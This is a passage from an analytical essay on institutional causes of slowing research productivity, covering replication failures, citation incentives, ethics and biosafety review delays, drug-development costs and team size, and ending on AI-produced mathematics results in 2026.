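The bigger problem is that they count a study as worthless if it fails any one test. One of the original signs of bad design was not consulting a systematic review of earlier research, but a trial can give the right answer without one. Some incomplete reports are easy to repair. About 60 percent of trial reports describe the treatment well enough to use, and in one study this rose to 90 percent after researchers checked references and contacted the authors. Unpublished trials can be useful too, since a company may have dropped a bad drug because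 of one. If a study keeps half its value each time it fails a test, then on average 75 percent of the value survives each stage and 42 percent survives all three. The waste is then 58 percent, and ending it would offset about 16 years.

The figures also come mainly from clinical trials. Chalmers and Glasziou originally wrote that the loss would exceed 85 percent if their estimates applied more generally, but people who repeat the number usually leave out that condition. In Britain, less than 10 percent of government and charitable spending on biomedical research went to evaluating treatments, while more than two thirds went to basic research.

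The second figure is an estimate that the United States spends $28 billion a year on irreproducible preclinical research, the laboratory work that comes before human trials. Leonard Freedman, Iain Cockburn and Timothy Simcoe published it in 2015. They took annual spending of about $56 billion and assumed that half of the work was irreproducible, but their own range for that share was 18 to 89 percent, or about $10 billion to $50 billion. They also counted all the money spent on an irreproducible experiment as lost, though an experiment may fail to replicate only because the paper left out a detail of the method.

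Even if the $28 billion figure is accurate, it is less than 4 percent of what the country spends on research and development. Recovering all of it would offset less than a year of the ordinary decline.

Both figures estimate the money spent on flawed studies, not lost progress. A few discoveries provide much of the value of science, and other scientists are especially likely to check and build on those. So even if half of all studies were useless, science could lose much less than half of its value.

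### Do citations discourage new ideas?

Packalen and Bhattacharya argue in *Stagnation and Scientific Incentives* (2020) that science has stagnated because universities and funders increasingly judge scientists by citations.

Their argument depends on the life cycle of an idea. When an idea is new, few people work on it and most attempts to use it fail, so papers about it get few citations. If it survives, other scientists learn how to use it, more of them work on it, and papers about it get more citations. A scientist who wants to be cited should therefore wait until many others are working on an idea before joining them. But ideas mature only if somebody does the early work, and when too few people do it, the next generation has fewer good ideas to develop.

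This explanation fits the timing of the slowdown better than most institutional explanations, because judging scientists by citations became common only over the last half-century. Funders also reward citations heavily, as the European Research Council's choices showed. But research productivity was already falling before citation counts became common, and it fell quickly at chip companies, where engineers don't depend on citations for promotion. Packalen and Bhattacharya offer a model but don't estimate how much exploration the incentive has prevented.

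Smaldino and McElreath suggest that chasing citations could also encourage scientists to make risky claims on fashionable topics, because even a wrong claim gets cited by the people who correct it.

Packalen and Bhattacharya want search engines and universities to measure how new the ideas in a paper are, and to reward scientists who use new ones. This would give exploratory work some credit, but scientists would soon learn to write papers that score well on the measure. Even without a novelty score, the use of "innovative", "groundbreaking" and "novel" in the abstracts of biomedical papers rose by at least 2,500 percent between 1974 and 2014.

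### Has replication got worse?

Unreliable research can explain a continuing slowdown only if it has become steadily more common. At the long-run rate of decline, research productivity fell by almost 40 percent between 2009 and 2018, the years that SCORE covered. For false findings to explain all of that decline, the replication rate would have had to drop from about 61 percent to about 38 percent. The SCORE team found no significant change by year of publication, but with only 164 papers, it had, by a rough calculation, only about an even chance of detecting a drop that large.

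The longest record is of statistical power. Smaldino and McElreath collected 44 reviews of power in the social and behavioural sciences, covering papers published between 1960 and 2011. On average, studies had a 24 percent chance of detecting a small effect, with no trend over time. This supports their argument that bad methods persist despite decades of complaints, but it also means that methods were just as bad by this measure in 1960, when research productivity was much higher.

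Other evidence points to no change or a slight improvement. The Center for Open Science, a non-profit, reports that SCORE researchers who reran the original analysis on the original data were more likely to get the published result if the paper was recent or the journal required authors to share data. In medicine, Glasziou said in a 2020 talk that waste had stayed at about the level he and Chalmers estimated in 2009, according to the Partnership Centre for Health System Sustainability's *What can be done about research waste?*

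Nobody knows how many findings from the 1930s would have replicated. If 70 percent did and 50 percent do now, the change would account for 9 percent of the 41-fold fall. Even if every finding from the 1930s had replicated, the share would be only 19 percent. A false finding can waste more work than the original study took, because other scientists may spend years trying to build on it, but this would explain more of the fall only if such waste had become more common.

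## Delays from ethics review, biosafety approval and clinical trial rules

Researchers need permission to experiment on people, animals or dangerous organisms, and getting it can take from a day to well over a year. Critics count this wait among the institutional causes of the slowdown. Unlike most of the others, it results from checks that governments introduced on purpose, after researchers had harmed people.

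### The abuses that led to review

From 1932 to 1972, the US Public Health Service studied about 400 Black men with syphilis around Tuskegee, Alabama, to see how the disease progressed. Its doctors never told the men what they had, and kept penicillin from them long after it had become the standard cure. A newspaper exposed the study in 1972, and Congress passed the National Research Act two years later. The Belmont Report of 1979, issued under that act, set out the principles of respect for persons, beneficence (doing good and avoiding harm) and justice. The National Academies trace today's American rules on human subjects to the report. Twenty federal agencies have signed the main set of rules, the Common Rule.

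US research productivity had already been falling for four decades when Congress acted, so ethics review can't have started the decline, though it could have added to it later.

### Who decides, and how long it takes

Under the Common Rule, research on people needs approval from an ethics review board, which Americans call an institutional review board or IRB. Riskier studies get a fuller review. Indiana University publishes the median times that the boards' accrediting body reported for 2022:

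| Type of review | Example | Who decides | Median time to approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exempt | An anonymous survey | Usually the board's staff | 10 days |
| Expedited | Taking small blood samples from healthy adults | One or two board members | 18 days |
| Full | A trial of a new drug | The whole board, at a meeting | 42 days |

Review times vary a lot between boards. Indiana's median for a full review ranged from 14 to 39 days over three quarters. Mount Sinai's *IRB Quarter 1 (Q1) Dashboard* (2025) gives the New York hospital system's median as 71 days for a full review and 47 for an expedited one.

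The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also reviews the first human trial of a new drug and has 30 days to stop it. Experiments on vertebrate animals need approval from an institutional animal committee, which includes a vet and someone from outside the institution. The Department of Agriculture and the Office of Laboratory Animal Welfare both set federal rules on animals, and the National Academies complain that these rules overlap.

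Ethics approval is only part of the wait. Goyal, Schibler and colleagues (2021), in *Assessment of North American Clinical Research Site Performance*, measured how long hospitals and clinics took to start nine large heart trials that began enrolling patients between 2004 and 2012. They started the clock when a site received the final plan for the trial, called the protocol:

| Step | Median, all sites | Median, fastest tenth of sites |
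|---|---|---|
| Ethics approval and drug shipment documents | 132 days | 34 days |
| Signing the contract | 143 days | 31 days |
| Permission to enrol patients, which requires both | 171 days | 56 days |
| From permission to the first patient | 66 days | 12 days |
| Whole start-up | 255 days | 106 days |

The times for the individual steps don't add up to the total because each is a separate median, and because sites seek ethics approval and negotiate the contract at the same time. About half the sites signed the contract before getting ethics approval. This limits how much time faster ethics review alone could save. If approval had taken no time, a typical site would still have waited about 143 days for its contract, only a month less than the 171 days it took to get permission to enrol. The saving would be larger at sites that don't start negotiating until the board has approved the study.

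Researchers and other committees cause some of the delay that people blame on ethics boards. *Variations in Institutional Review Board Approval* reports that the boards reviewing a 14-site study took an average of 14 days to approve it. The researchers had taken 45 days to submit it, and they took another 30 to start after approval. *Recruitment activities for a nationwide, population-based, group-randomized trial* describes a study across 48 facilities for American veterans, where separate research committees took up most of the time and the ethics boards needed only two to four weeks. The median wait for a facility's approval fell from 255 days to 94 between the two phases of recruitment, mainly because the study team hired someone who knew how ethics boards work.

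*A multisite study of performance drivers among institutional review boards* (Caligiuri, Allen and colleagues, 2017) examined 807 clinical trials at five University of California campuses. It found that approval took longer at campuses where more trials needed extra reviews, for example of radiation safety or of which costs a patient's insurance will cover. At three campuses, 15 percent of trials needed three or more of these reviews, and the median approval took 58 days. At the other two, half of trials needed that many, and the median was 85 days. The difference persisted among large, late-stage trials run at several sites, which suggests that the campuses were interpreting the same university policies differently.

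Caligiuri and colleagues also credit monthly feedback with cutting the median approval time from 103 days to 62 within three quarters. Part of that drop is probably an artefact, because they included only trials both submitted and approved during 2014, which excluded slow approvals of trials submitted late in the year. A trial submitted in September, for example, could count only if its board approved it within about four months.

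### One board or many

If forty hospitals take part in a trial, forty ethics boards may review the same protocol. Since 2018, NIH has required a single board for most of the multisite studies it funds, and in 2020 the Common Rule extended the requirement to most other federally funded multisite studies.

Comparisons from before and after the change mostly favour central boards:

| Study | Time with a central board | Time with local boards |
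|---|---|---|
| Nine heart trials, ethics and regulatory approval | 78 days | 165 days |
| The same trials, whole start-up | 199 days | 287 days |
| An influenza vaccine trial, ethics approval | 81 days | 121 days |
| The same trial, time to first patient | 126 days | 149 days |
| One cancer trials office, time in start-up | 79 working days | 114 working days |

The first two rows come from Goyal and colleagues. The vaccine figures come from an NIH comparison described in the pharmaphorum trade article *Don’t sweat an FDA sIRB mandate in clinical research*. The last row compares 41 studies of each kind and comes from a report to AACI, an association of American cancer centres.

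None of these comparisons assigned sites to boards at random, and sites that use their own board are often large university hospitals, which may be slow in general. Lamers-Johnson, Will and colleagues (2023), in *Factors Associated with IRB Review Time in a Non-Federally Funded Study*, found that approval took 103 days longer at sites affiliated with a major research university, even though every site in the study relied on a single board. Such differences between sites could account for much of the gap between central and local boards in the heart trials. In the vaccine trial, approval came 40 days sooner with a single board, but the first patient enrolled only 23 days sooner, presumably because something else held up the start.

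A central board saves time only if it replaces the local ones. *How do 66 European institutional review boards approve one protocol* covers a single study of brain injuries, which posed no risk to patients because doctors only observed them. The median wait for approval was 114 days. It was 98 days where one approval covered the whole country, and 189 where hospitals also reviewed the study extensively after the central board had. Sites that needed only local approval were the fastest, at 50 days, but there were just ten of them.

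The American rule seems to have run into the same problem. *Implementation of single IRB review for multisite human subjects research* (Green, Goodman and colleagues, 2023) reports on a workshop of people who run ethics boards and research offices. Most institutions still made researchers submit the study locally, and some of these local reviews amounted to a full ethics review. Hospitals have some good reasons for this, because they remain responsible for what happens to their patients, and an outside board may not know the state's laws or how local doctors normally treat a disease. The lead researcher also has to coordinate all the sites, usually with no training or extra staff. In *Recruiting underrepresented individuals in a double pandemic*, researchers at the University of Pittsburgh report that they delayed their trial by two months because single-board approval took much longer than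 expected.

The workshop's participants make a good case for exempting low-risk studies, though they were hardly neutral, since many of them run the local boards that the rule bypasses. The median expedited review takes only 18 days, and arranging for an outside board can be more work than getting approval from each site's own board. The National Academies suggest that agencies collect data on how the rule has worked and then revise it. It would have been better to plan this before applying the rule to almost everyone.

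### Nine days to the first patient

Ethics review can go quickly in an emergency. According to *Ethical review of COVID-19 research in the Netherlands*, Dutch committees took a median of 10.5 days to decide on Covid studies in 2020, compared with 98 days for ordinary research the year before. The committees took about half of those 98 days, and the rest passed while researchers answered questions. *Ethics review of studies during public health emergencies* reports that the World Health Organization's committee took an average of 15 working days during the West African Ebola epidemic.

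The fastest large example is RECOVERY, a British trial of treatments for people in hospital with Covid. In March 2020 it went from a draft protocol to its first patient in nine days. In June the researchers announced that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, cut deaths by about a third among patients on ventilators. The trial was deliberately simple. Every hospital used the same protocol and a short consent form, staff filled in one brief online form per patient, and the researchers got much of the rest of the information from National Health Service records.

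Nine days is about 4 percent of the typical start-up time in the heart trials. The comparison slightly overstates how much faster RECOVERY was, because it uses RECOVERY's first hospital and the median heart site. RECOVERY also had some advantages that would be hard to repeat in other trials. It tested drugs that doctors had used for years, hospitals were full of eligible patients, and the country's chief medical officers urged everyone to take part.

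Committees also sped up partly by reviewing Covid studies before others. *A snapshot of U.S. IRB review of COVID-19 research* describes American boards that moved these studies to the front, held extra meetings or set up special panels. Extra meetings would speed up any study, but a board can't put every study first. The same paper found that boards raised the same kinds of concern as usual, which is some evidence that they hadn't lowered their standards. This doesn't show whether they missed more problems, and few studies of approval times try to measure review quality.

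### Biosafety and dangerous pathogens

Biosafety rules protect laboratory staff and the public from the organisms that laboratories grow. Under NIH guidelines first issued in 1976, an institutional biosafety committee reviews work with engineered DNA, and most committees now also review other research on microbes. Laboratories that hold the most dangerous germs and toxins must also register with the Federal Select Agent Program, which screens their staff and inspects the premises. Sending some pathogens abroad requires an export licence.

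Measured approval times for biosafety review are harder to find than those for ethics boards. In Caligiuri and colleagues' data, trials that needed a biosafety review took a median of 81 days to get ethics approval, compared with 63 for multisite trials in general. These trials often involve gene therapies or live viruses, so they might have taken longer even without the biosafety review.

The case for caution is stronger in pathogen research than in most research, because an accident can harm people who never agreed to take part. The influenza strain that spread around the world in 1977 was almost identical to one that had disappeared twenty years earlier, and it probably came from a laboratory or a vaccine trial.

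On May 5, 2025, President Trump signed an order on the safety and security of biological research. It told agencies to replace their policies on "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which makes a pathogen deadlier or helps it spread, with stricter ones. The National Academies reported later that year that agencies had begun asking institutions to report any such research, but had given them no guidance beyond the order's broad wording. A university that can't tell which experiments are covered may report or halt harmless ones to be safe, so an unclear rule can cause more delay than a strict one.

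The National Academies offer three options. The first would put one agency in charge of all biosafety committees, including those at private laboratories, and would need new legislation. The second would exempt low-risk work from formal review but still require ordinary precautions such as gloves and masks. The third would leave the risk of accidents to local committees and have federal funders judge the risk of deliberate misuse before they award a grant, because universities have no expertise in intelligence or national security.

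The National Academies acknowledge a weakness in the third option, which is that research can produce unexpected and dangerous results. In 2001, Australian scientists trying to develop a contraceptive for mice announced that they had accidentally made a mousepox virus that killed even some vaccinated animals. A funder reading their proposal would have had little reason to worry. The second option looks like the safest improvement, since it frees the committees' time for experiments that could cause real harm.

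Few researchers work on dangerous pathogens, so these rules can't explain much of the national decline, even if they seriously delay research on vaccines.

### Eroom's law

Approval rules could have done the most damage in drug development, where productivity has fallen further than in the economy as a whole. In 2012 Jack Scannell and three colleagues reported that the number of new drugs the FDA approved per billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, had halved about every nine years since 1950, a total fall of about eighty-fold. They called the trend Eroom's law ("Moore" spelled backwards). In a later essay for the OECD, *Eroom’s Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D*, Scannell rounds the fall between 1950 and 2010 to a hundredfold. The ratio fell because spending kept growing while approvals stayed at 20 to 30 a year for decades.

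Scientific American's *Is Science Hitting a Wall?, Part 2* summarises the four causes that the 2012 paper proposed:

1. The "better than the Beatles" problem. Old drugs become cheap when their patents expire but work as well as ever, so a new drug has to beat them. It is as if every new song had to be better than the Beatles, their whole catalogue was free, and nobody ever tired of it.
2. The cautious regulator. Each scandal makes the rules stricter, and they rarely loosen again.
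3. The tendency to throw money at research. Companies responded to competition by hiring more people, and managers gained status from large budgets.
4. Too much faith in basic research and brute force. Companies expected molecular biology and the automated testing of huge numbers of chemicals to make drugs more likely to succeed in patients, and mostly they didn't.

In the later essay, Scannell puts the most weight on the first cause. About a third of American prescriptions were for cheap generic drugs in 1994, and more than 90 percent are now. This pushes companies out of areas where research went well, such as high blood pressure, and into those where it has mostly failed, such as advanced Alzheimer's disease.

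The same process also takes the best research tools out of use. Scientists test possible drugs on disease models, usually animals or cells, before trying them on people. An infected mouse is a good guide to whether an antibiotic will cure a person, so researchers found good antibiotics, and companies then had little reason to look for more. The diseases still worth investing in are those whose models predict poorly. Scannell argues that a model that ranks drugs correctly is usually worth more than the ability to test a hundred times as many drugs.

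Drug research productivity has halved every nine years, a fall of 7.4 percent a year. This is almost the same as the fall of about 7 percent a year in the chip industry, which doesn't need clinical trials to sell its products. The two figures measure different things, since one counts drugs and the other counts proportional growth, but the comparison shows that research productivity can fall this quickly without a cautious regulator.

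Higher standards also explain some of the measured decline. Before 1962, American companies had to show that a drug was safe but not that it worked. When the FDA later reviewed more than 3,000 products approved under the old rules, it found that nearly a third were ineffective. If the same share of the new drugs counted in 1950 were ineffective, the fall in effective drugs per dollar is under sixty-fold.

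Congress changed the law because of thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 children, mostly in Europe. Few of them were American, because an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, delayed approval by repeatedly asking the manufacturer for more evidence. Anyone who measured only approval times would have counted that delay as waste.

The rules do have a downside, though. Scannell says that doctors in the 1950s and 1960s treated many patients as "experimental material", and that this may have been extremely productive. Nobody has worked out how much of the decline stricter rules caused. But even if they had quadrupled the cost of developing a drug, they would account for only about a third of an eighty-fold fall, measured on a logarithmic scale.

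The downward trend ended around 2010, and the number of approvals has roughly doubled since then. Scannell attributes this mainly to genetics, which has made it easier to find good models for rare inherited diseases. The average new drug now treats fewer patients, so counting approvals exaggerates the recovery. Regulators also tend to accept smaller trials for rare diseases, so it is hard to tell how much of the recovery came from better science and how much from easier rules.

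The recovery also looks fragile. *The pharmaceutical productivity gap* (2024) examines the 200 largest drug companies and more than 80,000 trials between 2012 and 2023. It finds that efficiency has stabilised but not lastingly improved, largely because so many drugs fail late in testing. Deloitte's *A long view of pharmaceutical R&D productivity* puts the return on research at 7.0 percent in 2025, but 2.9 percent without the new class of weight-loss and diabetes drugs. The average cost of bringing a drug to market rose from $1.19 billion in 2010 to $2.67 billion in 2025.

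### Delay from rules and delay from biology

Reforming the rules can't shorten the time patients take to recover or die. The RECOVERY trial produced results within months partly because it needed to follow each patient for only 28 days. A trial of a drug to prevent heart attacks may take years to record enough heart attacks, however quickly an ethics board approves it.

Regulators have some control over how long a trial must wait for biological results, because they choose what it must measure. If a company only has to show that a cancer drug shrinks tumours, the trial can finish much sooner than if it has to show that patients live longer. But some drugs shrink tumours without extending survival, which is what patients care about, so the faster trial can be misleading.

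To see how much faster start-up could add, suppose a trial takes four years from protocol to result:

| Change in start-up | Days saved | k | Years gained | Share of the 41-fold fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From local boards to a central one (287 to 199 days) | 88 | 1.06 | 1 | 2% |
| From the median site to the fastest tenth (255 to 106 days) | 149 | 1.11 | 2 | 3% |
| From the median site to RECOVERY's speed (255 to 9 days) | 246 | 1.20 | 3 | 5% |

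These figures are generous because they assume that every field depends on clinical trials and that the team does nothing useful while it waits, though most researchers have other projects. Whatever the effect on research productivity, the benefit to patients could be large. If a treatment would save 10,000 lives a year, introducing it five months sooner would save about 4,000 people.

Recent reforms mostly aim to start trials sooner. In April 2025 the British government set a target of cutting trial set-up time from more than 250 days to 150 by March 2026. It also passed regulations, effective a year later, under which the drug regulator and an ethics committee give one combined decision. Meeting the target would let a trial start about 100 days sooner, which is worthwhile, but the trial itself would take as long as before.

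In the United States, the National Academies suggest deadlines for reviewers and "rolling" reviews, in which a board starts reading before the application is complete. They would reserve these for emergencies, rare diseases and other urgent research. The FDA has proposed a single-board rule of its own, but Green and colleagues point out that it would cover different studies from the two existing rules. Researchers would have to work out which of the three rules applied to them.

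### The limit set by the slowest steps

Suppose a new treatment takes ten years to develop, with six spent on trials and approvals and four on everything else. If researchers do everything else ten times faster, those four years shrink to 0.4, and the whole project takes 6.4 years, which is only about 1.6 times faster.

The general formula is known as Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, a computer designer who used the same reasoning about programs that run partly in parallel:

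speed-up = 1 / (f + (1 − f) / s)

Here f is the share of the time that stays fixed, and s is how many times faster the rest becomes. With f = 0.6 and s = 10, the overall speedup is 1 / 0.64, or about 1.56.

| Trials and approvals | Speed of everything else | Total time | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 years | Same as now | 10 years | 1 |
| 6 years | 10 times faster | 6.4 years | 1.6 |
| 6 years | 100 times faster | 6.04 years | 1.7 |
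| 6 years | Instant | 6 years | 1.7 |
| 4 years | Same as now | 8 years | 1.25 |
| 4 years | 10 times faster | 4.4 years | 2.3 |

Once the rest of the work is ten times faster, making it instant would save less than five more months, while shortening the trials and approvals by two years would still cut the total by two years. As the rest of the work gets faster, it matters more how much of the six years comes from rules and how much from biology.

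But the formula gives the time for one treatment, not the number of treatments researchers produce. A laboratory that finishes its part ten times faster can have ten times as many drugs in trials at the same time, if it can find the money and the patients. With today's disease models, most of the extra drugs would fail. About 1,500 cancer drugs were already in human trials in 2018, and Scannell says nearly everyone involved thought the models used to choose them were inadequate.

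Choosing better drugs to test would do more than speeding up approvals. Roughly one in ten drugs that enter human trials reaches the market. If better models raised that to one in five, the same number of trials would produce twice as many drugs, without any trial finishing sooner. Companies have too little reason to build such models, because once a trial confirms what a model predicted, competitors can use the discovery for free. This is also an institutional problem, but faster approvals would not fix it.

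## Larger teams and the cost of coordinating them

Teams have grown in nearly every kind of research, not just in projects that need many people, such as a drug trial across forty hospitals. In science and engineering, the average paper had 1.9 authors in 1955 and 3.5 in 2000. The average American patent had 1.7 inventors in 1975 and 2.3 in 2000. Even in mathematics, where people used to work mostly alone, the share of papers with more than one author rose from 19 to 57 percent between 1955 and 2000.

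Cunningham, Smyth and Smyth (2025), in *Shifting norms in scholarly publications*, analysed 17 million articles from 2000 to 2024 and found that author counts kept rising in all 23 fields they examined. The average computer science paper went from 2.6 authors to 4.6, and medical papers now average more than six. *Author Growth Outstrips Publication Growth in Computer Science* (2019) reports that the share of computer science papers with a single author fell from 34 percent in 1990 to 11 percent in 2012.

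If coordination takes up much of a large team's time, output per person should fall as teams grow. Universities and funders that push scientists into large teams would then be causing part of the slowdown. But a longer list of authors doesn't always mean that more people did the work.

### Bigger teams or longer author lists?

Gift authorship means listing someone as an author even though they contributed little, such as a department head. Cunningham and colleagues suspect that it has become more common. They divided the credit for each paper equally among its authors and found that output per author fell by about 10 percent between 2000 and 2020. It fell further after 2020, probably because the database is missing recent papers. The internet should have made collaboration easier, so they suggest that gift authorship may be cancelling out the gains.

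Their figures are weak evidence for this. The credit for each paper adds up to one, so average output per author is the number of papers divided by the number of people who published. Adding a department head who already publishes moves credit between authors and leaves the average unchanged. The average falls only if papers list people who otherwise wouldn't have published that year. This may be happening if, for example, laboratories now list technicians they once thanked in a footnote. But those technicians did some of the work, so listing them makes the count of researchers more accurate.

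Leibel knows of no evidence that undeserved authorship has changed much over time, and cites a study that found more figures and far more supplementary material in life science papers from 2013 than in papers from the early 1990s. Patents are also evidence that most of the growth in team size is real. Inventors have less reason than academics to add names, because American law restricts the list to people who helped conceive the invention. Yet inventors per patent grew by about 1.2 percent a year, almost as fast as the 1.4 percent for authors per paper.

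### The arithmetic of coordination

A team of n people contains n(n − 1) / 2 pairs who might need to talk to each other. Growing a team from five people to fifty therefore raises the number of pairs from 10 to 1,225.

The time each person spends on coordination rises more slowly than the team's total, because a larger team has more people to share the work. Suppose keeping up with one colleague takes half an hour a week. Each member of a five-person team then spends two hours a week keeping up with the other four. In a team of fifty, each member has 49 colleagues and spends 24.5 hours, about half of a 50-hour week.

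A sensible team would limit who has to talk to whom. For example, a director could divide the other 49 people into seven groups of seven, each with its own leader. Members would talk to everyone in their group, and the leaders would also talk to one another and to the director. That makes 21 pairs in each group and 28 among the leaders and director, or 175 in total. The average person would spend 3.5 hours a week on coordination, not much more than in the team of five.

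But hierarchy leaves some of the most experienced people with less time for research, because each group leader has 13 regular contacts while an ordinary member has six. A member who finds something useful to another group also has to pass it through two leaders, either of whom may not see why it matters. Dividing the labour so that each specialist handles one step reduces the number of meetings, but fewer people then understand the whole project well enough to notice when it is going wrong.

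In *Flat Teams Drive Scientific Innovation* (2022), Fengli Xu, Lingfei Wu and James Evans used about 90,000 scientists' descriptions of their own roles to estimate how hierarchical the teams behind 16 million papers were. Hierarchical teams produced less novel work than flat ones. Their leaders published more, but the people under them published less. Distance also seems to hinder teams. Yiling Lin, Carl Benedikt Frey and Lingfei Wu reported in *Nature* in 2023 that teams spread across several cities were less likely to make breakthroughs than teams in one place. Distant colleagues mostly worked together on technical tasks, and less often on conceiving and designing the research.

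Neither study assigned scientists to teams at random. A project that needs little new thinking may be easier to run from the top or to divide between cities, in which case the team's structure is a result of the project it works on. Both studies also rely at least partly on the disruption index, whose reliability for comparing teams is disputed.

### Do small teams make the bolder discoveries?

The best-known evidence against large teams is *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It* (Wu, Wang and Evans, 2017), whose final version appeared in *Nature* in 2019. Wu, Wang and Evans calculated disruption scores for 42 million papers from 1954 to 2014, along with software projects and American patents, and ranked each group separately by score. As teams grew from one member to fifty, the average rank fell by 70 percent for papers, 30 percent for patents and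 50 percent for software. Solo authors were as likely as five-person teams to write a paper in the top 5 percent by citations, but 72 percent more likely to write one in the top 5 percent by disruption.

Small and large teams often work on different problems, which could explain the pattern. One person can write a theory paper, but a particle physics experiment may need hundreds. Wu and colleagues compared papers by the same scientist in teams of different sizes, and adjusted for topic using the text of titles and abstracts. Nearly two thirds of the effect remained, so bold people's preference for small teams probably doesn't explain all of it. But the same scientist may keep a speculative idea for a solo paper and join a large team for routine work.

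Wu and colleagues also found that, among papers from 2008 to 2012 that acknowledged money from major government funders, those by small teams were no more disruptive than those by large ones. They suggest this may be because reviewers are cautious, because applicants write proposals to suit them, or because a small team gets locked into the plan it promised. If any of these is right, splitting a large funded team into several small ones would change little unless the funder also changed its rules.

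Using ranks also makes the effect look larger than it is. Most disruption scores are very close to zero, so a tiny difference in score can move a paper a long way up or down the ranking. *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* makes this point and reports a slight effect in the opposite direction. After adjusting for publication date and numbers of citations and references, it found that going from 2 authors to 25 raised the score by 0.09 standard deviations.

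Lin, Li and Wu (2025), in *Team Size and Its Negative Impact on the Disruption Index*, attribute that reversal to the reanalysis counting citations only from a paper's first five years. Small teams' papers often take longer to get noticed. When Lin, Li and Wu ran the same models with citation windows of ten years or more, small teams again scored higher on disruption.

Because so many choices were defensible, Leibel and Bornmann (2025), in *Introducing multiverse analysis to bibliometrics*, tried all the combinations at issue, running 320 versions of the analysis on about 108,000 papers. Larger teams were significantly less disruptive in 222 versions and significantly more disruptive in 38. Leibel and Bornmann considered 60 versions most plausible, all of which compared each author's papers with one another, and larger teams were significantly less disruptive in 58 of these. But the average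 difference between a team of two and a team of seven was only about 5 percent of a standard deviation. The gap between a typical author and one at the edge of the most disruptive tenth was six times as large.

### The dispute over reference lists

Huang and Xie argued in *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive* (October 2026) that the small-team advantage is mostly an artefact. Larger teams cite more references, and a paper with 60 references gives later authors more chances than a paper with 10 to cite one of its predecessors alongside it. That lowers its disruption score, however original it is. When Huang and Xie randomly deleted references from larger teams' papers until their lists were as short as those of solo authors, disruption scores rose with team size instead of falling.

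They also propose a new measure, which compares a paper with one reference at a time and averages the results. On this measure, disruption rises from 0.19 for solo authors to 0.25 for teams of ten or more. The new measure is also much better than the old one at distinguishing prize-winning papers from ordinary ones.

Lin, Yang and Wu (2026) replied within the month in *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science*. They pointed out that a reference with fewer than half as many citations as the new paper can never produce a negative score. Suppose 1,000 papers cite the new paper and 100 cite one of its references. The index treats it as consolidation when papers that cite the reference also cite the new paper. But even if all 100 do so, the score is (900 − 100) / 1,000, or +0.8. In their sample of 511 Nobel-winning papers, 107 had negative scores on the original index, and the new measure gave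 106 of those a positive score. One of these papers had extended another team's discovery of a new state of matter from rubidium to sodium.

This example suggests that the new measure partly reflects fame. A paper that is far more famous than its references will score highly almost automatically, which would help explain why the measure identifies prize winners so well. Larger teams' papers also get more citations on average, and that alone could raise their scores.

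But the reply doesn't support the claim about small teams either. Among papers with equally long reference lists, it found that teams were more likely than solo authors to score in the bottom 5 percent for disruption. This is evidence that teams do more of the most strongly consolidating work, but not that solo authors make more breakthroughs. Until researchers agree on a measure of disruption, the best estimate is that team size makes little difference to how disruptive a paper is.

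### Why did teams grow?

Team growth is an institutional fault only if scientists would work in smaller teams under better rules. It has at least three possible causes, which would show up differently in the data.

Expensive instruments explain why some physics papers have hundreds of authors, but they are not the main reason teams have grown, because teams have also grown in fields that don't need them. Social scientists wrote 17.5 percent of their papers in teams in 1955 and 51.5 percent in 2000, and mathematicians show a similar change. A paper that one economist would have written in 1955 may now have two authors.

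Specialisation fits the evidence better. If the burden of knowledge is the cause, teams should grow wherever knowledge accumulates, including in companies and within single disciplines. Cunningham and colleagues found that among five computing journals, the interdisciplinary ones had more authors per paper, but author counts had risen at all five since 1990.

Institutions may be making teams larger by rewarding collaboration. Joining more teams is an easy way to lengthen a CV, and Leibel adds that many countries judge research institutions partly by how much they collaborate, especially with partners abroad. If these rewards were the main cause, author counts should rise faster after a country adopts such an evaluation system than in similar countries without one, and much faster in universities than in companies. The patent figures are evidence against the second prediction, though they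 end in 2000 and many evaluation systems are newer.

Cheap communication probably also helped teams grow. That is hard to call a fault, because people can work with the right colleague and not just the nearest one.

### Output per person

Papers now have many more authors, but scientists don't seem to produce much less per head. In Leibel's data, output per person changed little when credit for each paper was divided among its authors, even though teams grew by about half. *Coauthorship and citation in scientific publishing* (2013) found a similar pattern in physics over a much longer period. The average group grew from just over one author to about four in a century, while papers per physicist stayed level or fell slightly.

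*A Century of Science* (2017) reports a less reassuring result, that the average scientist was named on about two papers a year throughout a 116-year period. If that number stays the same while each paper has more authors, there are fewer papers per scientist overall. The rise from 1.9 to 3.5 authors per paper between 1955 and 2000 would imply a 46 percent fall in papers per scientist. Comparisons over such long periods are unreliable because databases often confuse people with similar names, but the figure is useful as an upper estimate.

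| Estimate | Fall in papers per person | k | Years gained | Share of the 41-fold fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leibel's largest fall, in the life sciences | 9% | 1.10 | 2 | 3% |
| Cunningham and colleagues, all fields, 2000 to 2020 | 10% | 1.11 | 2 | 3% |
| Two papers a year throughout, 1955 to 2000 | 46% | 1.84 | 11 | 16% |

All three rows are based on the assumptions that coordination caused the whole fall and that a paper takes no more work than it used to. If papers now contain more experiments, as evidence from the life sciences suggests, the true loss from coordination is smaller than the rows show.

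The timing of team growth also fits the slowdown poorly. Cunningham and colleagues cite a count in which the average scientific paper stayed at about two authors from 1930 to 1970. At its long-run rate of decline, research productivity would have fallen about eightfold in those forty years, before most of the growth in teams.

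## AI in mathematics: research without grants, laboratories or trials

Mathematics and theoretical computer science in 2026 are the closest thing to a test of research outside the usual institutions. AI companies chose open problems, paid for the computing and had a program check many of the proofs, without needing a grant panel, an approval board or a journal. In August, OpenAI published ten results on problems where there had been no progress on the main question for at least a decade. Finding all ten solutions cost about $2,000 in computing at the rates OpenAI charges customers, according to its *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. On October 6 it released 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems. In Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026), the theorist Lance Fortnow wrote that, if the proofs held up, his field had made more progress in 24 hours than in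 the previous three decades.

### The local smoothing conjecture

If something shakes the whole rim of a round pond at once, ripples run inwards, pile up at the centre and spread out again. The water in the middle rises very high, but only for a moment. In 1991 Christopher Sogge conjectured that the most extreme focusing is always brief for waves in general, so that at a typical moment the focusing is much weaker than in the worst case.

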